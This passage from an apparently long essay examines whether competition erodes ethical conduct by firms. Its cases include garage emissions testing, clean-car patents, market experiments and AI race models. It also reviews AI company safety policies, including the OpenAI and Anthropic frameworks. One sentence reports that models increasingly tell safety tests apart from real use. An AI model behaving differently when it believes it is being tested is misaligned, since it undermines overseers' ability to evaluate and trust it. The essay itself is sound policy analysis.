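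New garages responded most strongly to competition. Each neighbouring garage raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established one. About 40 per cent of new entrants stopped testing within a year, and they could not offer a cheap first test to win customers. This fits the argument from selection, that pressure is greatest on firms close to failing. Competition had no clear effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

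A check by Bennett and colleagues on 442 facilities that test only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars and utility vans, raises a doubt about the main result. Their pass rate fell by about 0.8 points for each neighbour, a much larger change than the main result and in the opposite direction. These facilities have no customers to lose, so competition for customers cannot explain the fall. Crowded areas probably differ in some way that the controls miss, at least for fleets.

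The results for ordinary garages match what Dewatripont and Tirole predict when prices are fixed and customers prefer bad conduct. They do not test the rest of the theory, that competition would be harmless if garages could set their own prices. Bennett and colleagues compared garages on either side of the boundary between the $27 and $11 zones and found no clear difference in how they responded to competition, but the $16 gap is trivial compared with the price of a year's repairs.

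Competition between neighbours probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier researchers who studied older exhaust tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that testers fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Even a garage with no competitor within two blocks has a reason to please its customers, because they can drive a little further.

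Bennett and colleagues cite similar behaviour elsewhere. When a third agency began competing to rate American companies' bonds, ratings rose, which benefited the companies that paid for them. Liver-transplant centres with competitors exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list, but so many did it that the effect on patients' health was negligible. Cai and Liu (2009) linked competition to tax avoidance among Chinese manufacturers. Avoiding tax, like leaving guards off a press, helps a firm even if its customers want nothing improper.

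### Green customers and clean cars

In the New York tests, drivers benefited at the expense of air quality. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues, 2023) studies a market in which some customers want less pollution.

Their model has two car makers, only one of which has a chance to develop a cleaner car. If it succeeds, its car pollutes less by a factor γ (a γ of 2 means half as much pollution), and buyers who dislike polluting will pay more for it. The strength of that dislike is δ, and a successful firm can charge γ^δ times its cost. If it fails, it has to share the market with an equally good rival. Under perfect collusion the two firms then split the monopoly profit. Under full competition they earn nothing. The probability z that the firm develops the cleaner car depends on how much it chooses to spend on research, and comes to

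z = (Δ / κ)(1 − 1 / γ^δ)

where κ reflects the cost of research and Δ measures competition, from 0.5 for perfect collusion to 1 for full competition. A firm that is colluding has less to gain from a cleaner car because it already makes a decent profit from the old one.

Suppose the new car would pollute half as much and κ is 0.2.

| Premium that buyers would pay | Chance of a cleaner car, colluding firms | Chance of a cleaner car, competing firms |
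|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7% | 17% | 33% |
| 15% | 32% | 65% |

Competition has no effect in the first row, because there is no profit in a cleaner car that buyers do not value. In the last row, it adds 33 percentage points. Competition and buyers' preference for cleaner cars therefore strengthen each other. But if research is expensive enough, competition still raises total pollution, because cheaper cars sell in larger numbers.

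To test the prediction about innovation, Aghion and colleagues compared patents from 7,060 firms in the car industry in 1998–2002 and 2008–2012. They counted patents on electric, hydrogen and similar cars as clean and patents on the internal-combustion engine as dirty. They used surveys in 25 countries to measure people's willingness to pay for the environment. They had no figures for each firm's sales by country, so they estimated how much each country mattered to a firm from where the firm had filed patents in earlier decades.

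At an average level of competition, clean patents grew 16 per cent faster than dirty ones for each standard deviation that customers' attitudes became greener. The difference was 20 per cent where competition was one standard deviation stronger and about 12 per cent where it was one standard deviation weaker. With all the controls included, competition had no significant effect of its own.

The interaction between greener attitudes and stronger competition is fairly modest and comes mainly from dirty patents. When Aghion and colleagues looked at clean and dirty patents separately, the combination clearly reduced dirty patents, but the rise in clean ones was not statistically significant. Patents also measure effort and invention, which may have little to do with the cars people drive.

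The share of clean innovations rose by 35 percentage points between the two periods. In the fitted model, a doubling of fuel prices accounted for 20.2 points of that increase, while changes in attitudes and competition together lowered the share by 1.1 points. People in most of the countries had become less willing to pay for the environment. The researchers calculate that realistic increases in both competition and green attitudes could raise clean innovation as much as a 17 per cent rise in fuel prices worldwide. That would be useful, but governments could get the same result with a fuel tax, whatever drivers thought about the environment.

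### Selling the life of a mouse

Studies of industries always leave some doubt about what else differed between the more and less competitive markets. In an experiment, researchers can reduce that doubt by assigning people to markets at random.

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech compared people's willingness to let a mouse die for money when they decided alone and when they traded in a market. The mice were left over from laboratory breeding and due to be killed. If a participant chose to save one, the experimenters bought it and paid for its care. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46 per cent of the 124 people who decided alone would let a mouse die for €10 or less. Another 72 people were paired as buyers and sellers, and each pair could divide €20 if they agreed to let the seller's mouse die. Of these sellers, 72 per cent would accept its death.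 In a larger market, with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76 per cent, and prices fell sharply. Falk and Szech found only small differences between individual and market decisions when the choice involved ordinary goods and no moral question.

Most of the change in this experiment happened without competition, although people often cite it as evidence against competition. Moving from a lone decision to a pair, in which one seller and one buyer trade without rivals, raised the figure by 26 points. Adding rivals raised it by another 4 points, and with only 36 sellers in the pairs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The fall in prices is better evidence that competition had an effect, since sellers in the larger market were letting mice die for less money.

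The larger market also gave sellers the excuse that someone else would do it. With seven buyers, at most seven mice could be sold. As long as seven other sellers were willing, a seller who refused changed which mice died but not how many. This excuse does not explain the large first jump, because in a pair either person could save the mouse by refusing.

Two differences between the lone decision and the pair may help explain the result. A lone participant chose once, while the pairs bargained repeatedly. A mouse's death was also worth €10 to the lone participant but €20 to the pair, so anyone who cared about the other person's earnings had an extra reason to agree. The economists Friedrich Breyer and Joachim Weimann objected that the labels "seller" and "buyer" were misleading, since the two roles were the same and the pair was just dividing a sum of money. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*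 (2014), they call the claim that markets erode morals unfounded and argue that the results point in exactly the opposite direction. That seems to go too far, but the experiment is much better evidence about bargaining than about the number of sellers.

The experiment in Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015) was closer to an ordinary product market. Firms could make a cheap product that harmed a third participant or a more expensive one that reduced the harm, and consumers chose which to buy. Many Swiss participants were willing to give up money to avoid the harm, and the responsible product sold at a higher price. This behaviour generally persisted when the experimenters increased competition between sellers or gave consumers less information.

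The harmful product was significantly more common in the Chinese experiment than in the Swiss one, even though participants in both countries showed similar concern for others in choices outside a market. In both countries, people showed less concern as consumers than in a comparable decision made alone. What people say or do about a cause elsewhere may therefore be a poor guide to what they will pay for in a shop. However, the stakes were small and a firm in a laboratory cannot go bankrupt, so the experiment leaves out much of the pressure that Alchian described.

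### Forty-five experiments at once

Two careful teams can reach different conclusions because they create competition and test moral behaviour in different ways. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how much such choices matter. They invited research teams to design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, randomly selected 45 of the 95 designs they received, and randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to the selected experiments.

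On average across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by a little less than a tenth of a standard deviation. For example, if people who are not competing give an average of £5 of their earnings to charity, and most give between £3 and £7, an effect of this size would lower the average gift by less than 20p.

Results differed between designs by more than chance can explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the standard error of a typical result. Each design had about 400 participants, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.1 standard deviations, so the true effects would have a spread of about 0.16 standard deviations. If they followed a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in around three designs out of ten. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could therefore honestly report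 that competition improves behaviour, and repeating it with more participants would make her more confident in that conclusion.

This spread applies to the mouse experiment and the Swiss and Chinese markets too. The pooled figure is a better guide than any single design, although it averages over studies that define competition and morality in many different ways, and people playing for small sums online may not behave like managers whose jobs are at risk. The figure gives critics of competition some support, but it does not support the large effects that the most famous experiment seemed to show.

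### Managers with less to fear

To find out what sheltered firms do with their slack, researchers need firms that gained it more or less by accident. Something close to this happened in the United States in the 1980s, when many states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Under a typical law, an investor who bought a large stake without the board's approval could not merge with the company for several years. This somewhat eased the pressure on managers who had feared losing their jobs in a takeover.

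Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used these laws in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). Each law protected companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. They could therefore compare factories in the same place owned by protected and unprotected companies, and rule out the local economy as an explanation for any differences.

Wages rose at the protected companies, especially for white-collar workers. In an earlier paper on the same laws, Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated the increase at 1 to 2 per cent, or about $500 a year. The companies closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. These findings fit Hicks's idea of the quiet life. Managers did not rush to expand their companies, and they seem to have avoided unpleasant decisions, including some that would have put people out of work.

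Workers whose factory stayed open probably saw this as a kindness, but the people who would have worked in the new factory never knew about it. The larger rise for white-collar staff fits Alchian and Kessel's expectation that senior people get most of the perks. It also resembles how sheltered American banks shared their rents mainly with men.

The effect of protection from takeovers depended on how competitive the industry was. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller, in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010), divided companies by how concentrated their industries were. After the laws passed, profitability dropped significantly in the less competitive industries, where wages, overheads and the cost of supplies all rose. In competitive industries there was no significant change. When newspapers first reported the laws, share prices had fallen in the less competitive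 industries and hardly reacted in the others.

This supports Alchian's point that a manager needs shelter from both rivals and shareholders to have much freedom. A manager with ninety-nine rivals gains little freedom when his shareholders lose the power to replace him, because his rivals will still punish a rise in costs.

The design has a serious weakness, though. In *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018), Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry argue that the laws did not protect companies as simply as researchers had assumed. Many companies already had their own takeover defences, states passed several kinds of takeover law, and court decisions changed how much protection each law gave. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws, so their protection was not accidental. Karpoff and Wittry re-examined nine earlier studies, each of a different outcome, and found that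 accounting for these facts substantially changed the conclusions.

The idea that protected managers settle into a quiet life is plausible, but the evidence for it is shaky. This set of laws is a poor way to test whether those managers became less alert, so we can't conclude that they stayed as alert as before either. Even taken at face value, the takeover studies cover wages, costs and profits, but not gifts to charity, honesty towards customers or harm to strangers.

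The hospital mergers and the New York garages that had no neighbours are a closer test for those values. A garage without neighbours can fail a dirty car with less risk of losing the owner to a nearby competitor. Bennett and colleagues found that 10.9 per cent of these garages were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1 per cent of garages that had neighbours. A few of the sheltered garages may have used their freedom to test honestly, but the two groups were otherwise very similar. These records suggest that most sheltered firms do not behave very differently from the rest, although Bell Labs did something remarkable with its slack.

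### Customers and the number of sellers

Competition made the garages less honest but seems to have made car makers somewhat cleaner. A simple explanation is that the garages' customers wanted a dishonest test, while some of the car makers' customers wanted a cleaner car.

| Setting | What the paying customers wanted | What happened with more competition |
|---|---|---|
| New York garages | A pass, whether or not the car deserved it | More lenient tests |
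| Car makers | Cleaner cars, in some countries more than others | A stronger shift from dirty to clean patents where attitudes became greener |
| American hospitals | Lower prices, in the case of insurers | Less charity care in Gruber's study, no clear change in Garmon's |
| Swiss laboratory market | A less harmful product, for many consumers | Little change |

The hospitals differ from the other three cases because patients who receive charity care have no money to take elsewhere, and insurers don't want to pay for that care, though they don't object to it. The hens on the egg farm are in the same position as these patients, unless shoppers care about them.

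The four settings differ too much for a comparison to prove much. New York's garages had fixed prices, unlike the car makers, and the hospitals were often non-profits. Only Aghion and colleagues measured both customers' attitudes and competition in the same industry. They found that attitudes mattered at every level of competition they considered, while competition alone had no clear effect. This is good evidence that customers matter at least as much as the number of sellers, but it comes from one industry and a rather indirect measure of who the customers were.

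Customers' wishes also have to affect where they spend their money. Owners of luxury cars presumably liked a lenient test as much as anyone, but garages had less reason to offer them one because these owners were unlikely to go elsewhere. The Chinese participants cared about other people as much as the Swiss did, but bought more of the harmful product. A survey of people's values would not have revealed either difference.

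None of these studies covers the extremes discussed in the theoretical arguments. A garage with no neighbour within two blocks may have several within a mile, and the average hospital in Garmon's sample faced about as much competition as it would in a market split equally between two or three hospitals. The studies therefore show the effects of having somewhat more or fewer rivals. They cannot show whether perfect competition would eventually remove every unprofitable value, or what a firm would do if nobody could ever challenge it.

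## Models of safety and alignment among competing AI companies

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, so there are few to compare, and the worst accidents people fear from these systems have not happened. Much of the argument about whether competition makes these companies careless therefore rests on mathematical models. The four models below have conflicting results about competition, largely because they cover different kinds of harm.

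### A race to build the first powerful AI

The race model of AI development goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

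A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a much better one by giving up some safety.

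Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 per cent, which raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The cut also increases the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The team therefore makes the cut, and its rival does the same. Both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. Each team still has an even chance of winning, but half of all races now end in disaster.

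In general, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability settle at

s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, each has only a one in five chance of winning anyway, so a cut of 0.01 costs it just 0.002. The extra chance of winning is as large as before, and safety falls to 0.2.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when e is 1:

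| What the teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous because the leader can then be only as safe as its lead allows. Suppose everyone knows that one team is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the other team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and at full enmity it would. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Teams that don't know how close the race is have no reason to take extra risks when it is close.

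Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 10 and full enmity (e = 1), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. When μ and e are both low, letting teams know everyone's capability can also be safer than letting them know only their own.

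The result depends most on enmity. If e were 0.5 in the two-team example, both teams would choose complete safety, and at e = 0 no team would cut corners, however many rivals it had. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. A single team would take every precaution, because skipping any would add risk and bring no advantage. But in the model, any working AI is a success, whatever its owner does with it. At full enmity, the other teams are as badly off after a rival's success as after a disaster. So the model supports merging as a protection against accidents but doesn't address whether a monopolist would use the AI for its own ends.

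The teams also compete only on speed. A careful team therefore cannot make up for being slower by lowering its price, whereas an honest doctor in Dewatripont and Tirole's model can keep her patients by charging a little less.

### People playing the race

Real people may not reason like these teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants played rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid a little more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

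The winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Even at 90 per cent, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Two players who chose Safe for all nine rounds would tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, she would win outright but run a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, and could expect about 99 units. If both chose Unsafe every time, they could expect only about 7 units each.

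The analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. On average they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and about 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they did not. People's earlier choices among gambles also did not predict how they played. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people were not behaving as expected, and it contained a much larger share of South Africans than the 60 per cent group. Both facts make its higher figure harder to interpret.

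The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 per cent of the time.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

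Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. The setback also hit only the winner, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model hits everybody. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that people become more reckless when their rivals are reckless, so in a real race one company's bad decision could spread to the others.

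### Deployers that pay for their accidents

Most companies that use AI are not trying to build the first powerful system. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models such companies as competing deployers that buy access to one developer's model. A travel agency, for example, might use the model in a chatbot that answers customers' questions. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may damage its reputation or have to pay a fine.

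The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains with it over a fee, adds safety training of its own, and competes for customers. An agency's cost per booking is

C = a + b / N^β

where N is the amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b reflects how expensive accidents are, and β how quickly more data prevents them. The developer's data count towards N, but for less than the agency's own, because they are less relevant to travel.

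An agency that prevents accidents lowers its costs and can sell more bookings, some of which it takes from other agencies. Those captured sales are a gain to the agency but not to the industry. If there are m agencies, and γ measures how similar their services are on a scale from 0 to 1, then the agency's gain from a small saving is

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

times the gain to all the agencies together. With five agencies and γ = 0.5, this comes to 2.33. A saving that adds £1 to the industry's profit adds £2.33 to the agency's and takes £1.33 from its rivals. Competing agencies therefore pay for more safety than they would if they were trying to maximise their joint profit.

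Adding competitors can still reduce safety. The next table uses Tsoy's formulas with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, with the safety data behind each chatbot indexed to 100 when two agencies compete.

| Number of agencies | Level when they compete | Level that maximises industry profit | Level that is best for firms and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |

Each of the five agencies has fewer customers, so it gains less from making each booking slightly cheaper to provide. Its chatbot is worse than it would be with two agencies, though it is now much further above the level the industry would choose. If the agencies' services were more alike, competition could push safety above the level in the last column too.

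The table applies as long as the agencies pay for some of the training themselves. The developer has more reason to invest in training as the number of agencies grows, because one round of training improves the model for all of them. With enough agencies, the developer may do so much training that the agencies add none, and total safety then rises with the number of agencies.

However, the developer may also do too little training, because it pays the whole cost and recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose £1 million of training would save ten agencies £200,000 each. If the developer can bargain for 40 per cent of the savings, it would earn only £800,000 from the training, so it doesn't do it. The agencies could gain by paying for the training together, but each bargains separately, after the developer has decided. A fee for each use makes the problem worse than a subscription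 does, because it discourages agencies from using the model and reduces the developer's profit from safety. Competition among the agencies can raise what the developer earns from safety, because it makes each agency value safety more than the industry as a whole does.

A minimum safety standard for deployers has no effect if they already meet it. A higher standard makes them invest more and doesn't lead the developer to invest less. If regulators instead audit the developer's model and require more training, deployers may do less of their own, but total safety doesn't fall. As long as deployers still pay for some training, a moderate requirement on the developer also raises the industry's profit, because the developer was doing too little.

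Higher fines for accidents increase b and make safety more valuable to deployers. Subsidies also raise investment, and the government could recover some of the public money spent on them by taxing the companies that benefit. If the rules are too strict, deployers may stop using the model or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce all these rules perfectly.

The favourable result for competition depends on deployers bearing the cost of accidents. If a customer never learns that the advice was wrong, or if the accident harms somebody else, b may be close to zero and competition gives the agency little reason to prevent accidents. Even the last column of the table leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy limits the analysis to ordinary errors such as toxic language and bad advice, and excludes catastrophes. The main model has only one developer,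 so it does not include a race between developers.

### Companies with opposite biases

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether a person can get good advice from several AI models when none of them shares her goals. One of their examples is a doctor who consults medical models backed by drug companies. Each company prefers patients to get better treatment, other things being equal, but also wants to sell its own drug.

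Suppose a patient needs one of two drugs. Drug A would do her 6 points of good and drug B would do 8. Each company values a sale of its own drug at 3 points.

| | Value of prescribing drug A | Value of prescribing drug B |
|---|---|---|
| To the doctor | 6 | 8 |
| To company A | 9 | 8 |
| To company B | 6 | 11 |
| Average of the two companies | 7.5 | 9.5 |

Company A would prefer the worse drug. But the average of the two companies' values is 1.5 points above the doctor's for both drugs, so it ranks them as she does. The general condition is that

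u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + k

where u is what the user gains from a decision, U₁, U₂ and so on are what the companies gain from it, the w's are weights that are never negative and add up to at most 1, and k is a constant. The two sides have to be close for every decision and every possible state of the world, such as every illness the patient might have. In the example each weight is a half and k is −1.5.

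When the companies' average payoff matches the doctor's, some company is guaranteed to want to correct her mistakes, even if nobody calculates the average. If she prescribes drug A, she loses 2 points compared with the better choice. The companies also lose 2 on average, because company A gains 1 and company B loses 5. Company B therefore has a reason to design its model to tell her the truth, so a situation in which she keeps prescribing the wrong drug cannot last.

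Now suppose both companies own shares in drug A, and each gains 3 points when anyone prescribes it. Both value drug A at 9 and drug B at 8, so any weighted average of their valuations gives the same scores. Neither company wants the doctor to find out that drug B is better. Adding a hundred more companies with shares in drug A would not help her. Something similar could happen if all AI companies earned more when people spent longer talking to their models. A company would then gain by telling a tired user to go to bed only if that advice won it enough new customers.

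Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result, and in all of them the companies commit in advance to how their models will behave. In the first, the doctor knows how each model behaves and interprets its answers perfectly. She does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, if such a model could have taught her the best decision. In the second, she reports her beliefs honestly but sometimes makes mistakes. She still comes close to the best result if a conversation with a perfectly aligned model would have taught her roughly how good each of her options was. In the third, which is most like ordinary shopping, she tries every model and then uses only the best one. This version needs no further assumptions about what she and the models know, but she must be able to judge which model is best for her, which a patient choosing a medical chatbot may not be able to do.

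One experiment tested whether a weighted average of competing AI models' judgements could match a person's. A language model with a particular prompt stood in for the person and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. A hundred reworded versions of the prompt stood in for the competing models. The best weighted average of their judgements matched the "person's" much better than any single version's did. Experiments with film ratings and answers to opinion polls gave similar results.

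The best weighted average of the models can never do worse than the best single model, since it can give that model all the weight, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The rewordings may also be too favourable a test, because they are likely to err in many directions, whereas companies in the same business can have a reason to err in the same direction. The polls are a better test, because they compare real people's answers with those of existing language models.

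When the condition holds, competition gives users what they want, even if that is a false sick note.

### Competition and clean power

Emissions from data centres are an externality too. *Power Couple?* (2026), by Luyi Gui and Tinglong Dai, models a government that decides how much renewable power to make available and an AI developer that decides how capable a system to build. Renewable power is cheaper but limited, so the developer uses all of it before turning to fossil fuels. In the case that matters here, the value of an AI system grows at least as fast as the energy it needs.

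Suppose a lone developer can build either the most advanced system, which would use 100 units of electricity, or a smaller one, which would use 40. Only 40 units of renewable power are available, at £1 million each, and fossil power costs £2 million a unit. The advanced system would bring in £200 million and cost £160 million to run. The smaller system would run entirely on renewable power, bringing in £60 million and costing £40 million. The developer would make a profit of £40 million from the advanced system and £20 million from the smaller one, so it builds the advanced system and burns fossil fuel.

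If a competitor brought those earnings down to £150 million and £50 million, the advanced system would lose £10 million and the smaller one would make £10 million, so the developer would stay within its renewable supply. But if rising demand then doubled both systems' earnings, the advanced system would again be more profitable.

Gui and Dai find that when two developers compete, at least one runs entirely on renewable power if demand is at an intermediate level. Both use some fossil power if demand is high, and the market supports only one developer if demand is low. They found this by trying many different numbers and have not proved it in general.

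The middle range may not last long. In Gui and Dai's example based on American data, both developers rely partly on fossil power once the market is worth more than about $170 billion, and they note that American investment in AI reached about $286 billion in 2025. Their example based on Chinese data has room for only one developer, although several companies in China compete to train AI models. The figures are rough because the estimate of how quickly value grows with capability rests on three years of data for each region.

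### What buyers notice and what winners keep

The same company could face all of these pressures. Suppose an AI developer can spend a month either making its chatbot's advice more accurate or taking precautions against a catastrophe. Its customers will notice better advice, and a rival gives the company more reason to provide it. The precautions would protect everyone, including people who use other companies' models, so customers have little reason to choose the company because of them. If the precautions also delay the next release, a rival gives the company a reason to skip them. Tsoy and Collina and colleagues mostly study advice like the chatbot's, and Armstrong and colleagues mostly study catastrophes, so their results can all be true at once.

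Emissions do not fit this division, because competition can reduce them even though customers don't notice them. In Gui and Dai's model, a competitor makes the most advanced system less profitable, so the developer may decide that it isn't worth the cost of fossil power. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the winner's prize is the same size however many teams take part. But a company has much less to gain from being first if others can soon offer an equally good system at a lower price. That would lower e, because a team would lose less when a rival succeeded, and the teams would choose more safety even if their number stayed the same.

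## How AI companies have behaved under competition

Every company that trains the most capable AI models has rivals, so there is no AI monopoly to compare them with. Outsiders can see what a company did and what reason it gave, but not what it would have done without rivals.

The broadest survey of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, though most such measures are still voluntary. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Competition has therefore not removed every costly precaution. But Bengio and colleagues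 also report that safety tests have become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Customers who want to reward the more careful company will therefore struggle to identify it.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. Competition between developers or states tied for the most severe, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. The concentration of power was also among the five most severe risks. The experts estimated that, with practical precautions, it would still have a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while competition would not. They therefore seem to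 think that competition is easier to make safe than a concentration of power, though Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures describe beliefs, not real frequencies.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025), OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that could significantly raise the risk of severe harm until its safeguards reduce that risk enough. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

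OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards would do less good after a rival's release. Suppose the rival's model helps anyone plan a cyberattack. If ChatGPT refuses, the attacker uses the other model, so the refusal prevents very little. The argument works only if the rival's model is about as capable as ChatGPT and as easy to get.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the opening line of OpenAI's clause on careless rivals, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) summarises as "we may adjust our requirements." The Decoder noted that the new version of the framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports were right, OpenAI was already cutting precautions to release models sooner, without needing a careless rival to justify it.

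OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum, but possibly a very low one. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and a careless rival's scored 40, OpenAI could drop to 41, and then to 21 if the rival fell to 20. The least careful company would set the minimum for every company with such a rule, much as the least ethical firm does in Dewatripont and Tirole's most competitive markets. The condition about overall risk gives more protection, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself. The clause may also not last, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

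Anthropic used to make a firmer promise, though it too had an exception for when rivals were careless. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But if another developer reached such a level without equivalent safeguards, the 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its own, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk.

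Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic still lists safeguards that it plans to adopt regardless of what others do, but its commitments to delay now depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
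| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are as good |
| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could afford | A significant effort to match it, though not necessarily a delay |
| It has no clear lead, and a close competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

The first two rows apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race behaves much as the first row describes, because it can be only as safe as its lead allows. The last row follows from what the others omit, and it describes the situation that people worried about a race fear most.

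Anthropic's stated reason for giving up the pledge is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". So it gave up the pledge because it expected that a rival might force it to choose between the pledge and its competitive position, not because one already had.

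In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its tests could no longer settle whether a model was dangerous, since its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and this neither allowed it to argue that the risk was low nor showed that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. The highest level of security it might need was, according to the research institute RAND, "currently not possible", and would probably require help from national security agencies. The American government had also turned towards competitiveness and growth.

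A monopolist would have the same problems with its tests and security. But it could wait for a laboratory trial to finish without losing customers to a newer model, so competition makes these problems worse even where it doesn't cause them. A simpler explanation is that the pledge might one day have stopped Anthropic from selling its best product, which any company would want to avoid, with or without rivals.

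Some of Anthropic's account supports the other side of the dispute. It had hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top", and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's against questions about biological weapons. In Alchian's theory, firms copy whatever successful firms have in common, and here AI companies copied a precaution. But Anthropic says those safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so they are weak evidence about what companies will copy when a precaution is expensive. Companies may also have been preparing for laws that several governments were considering.

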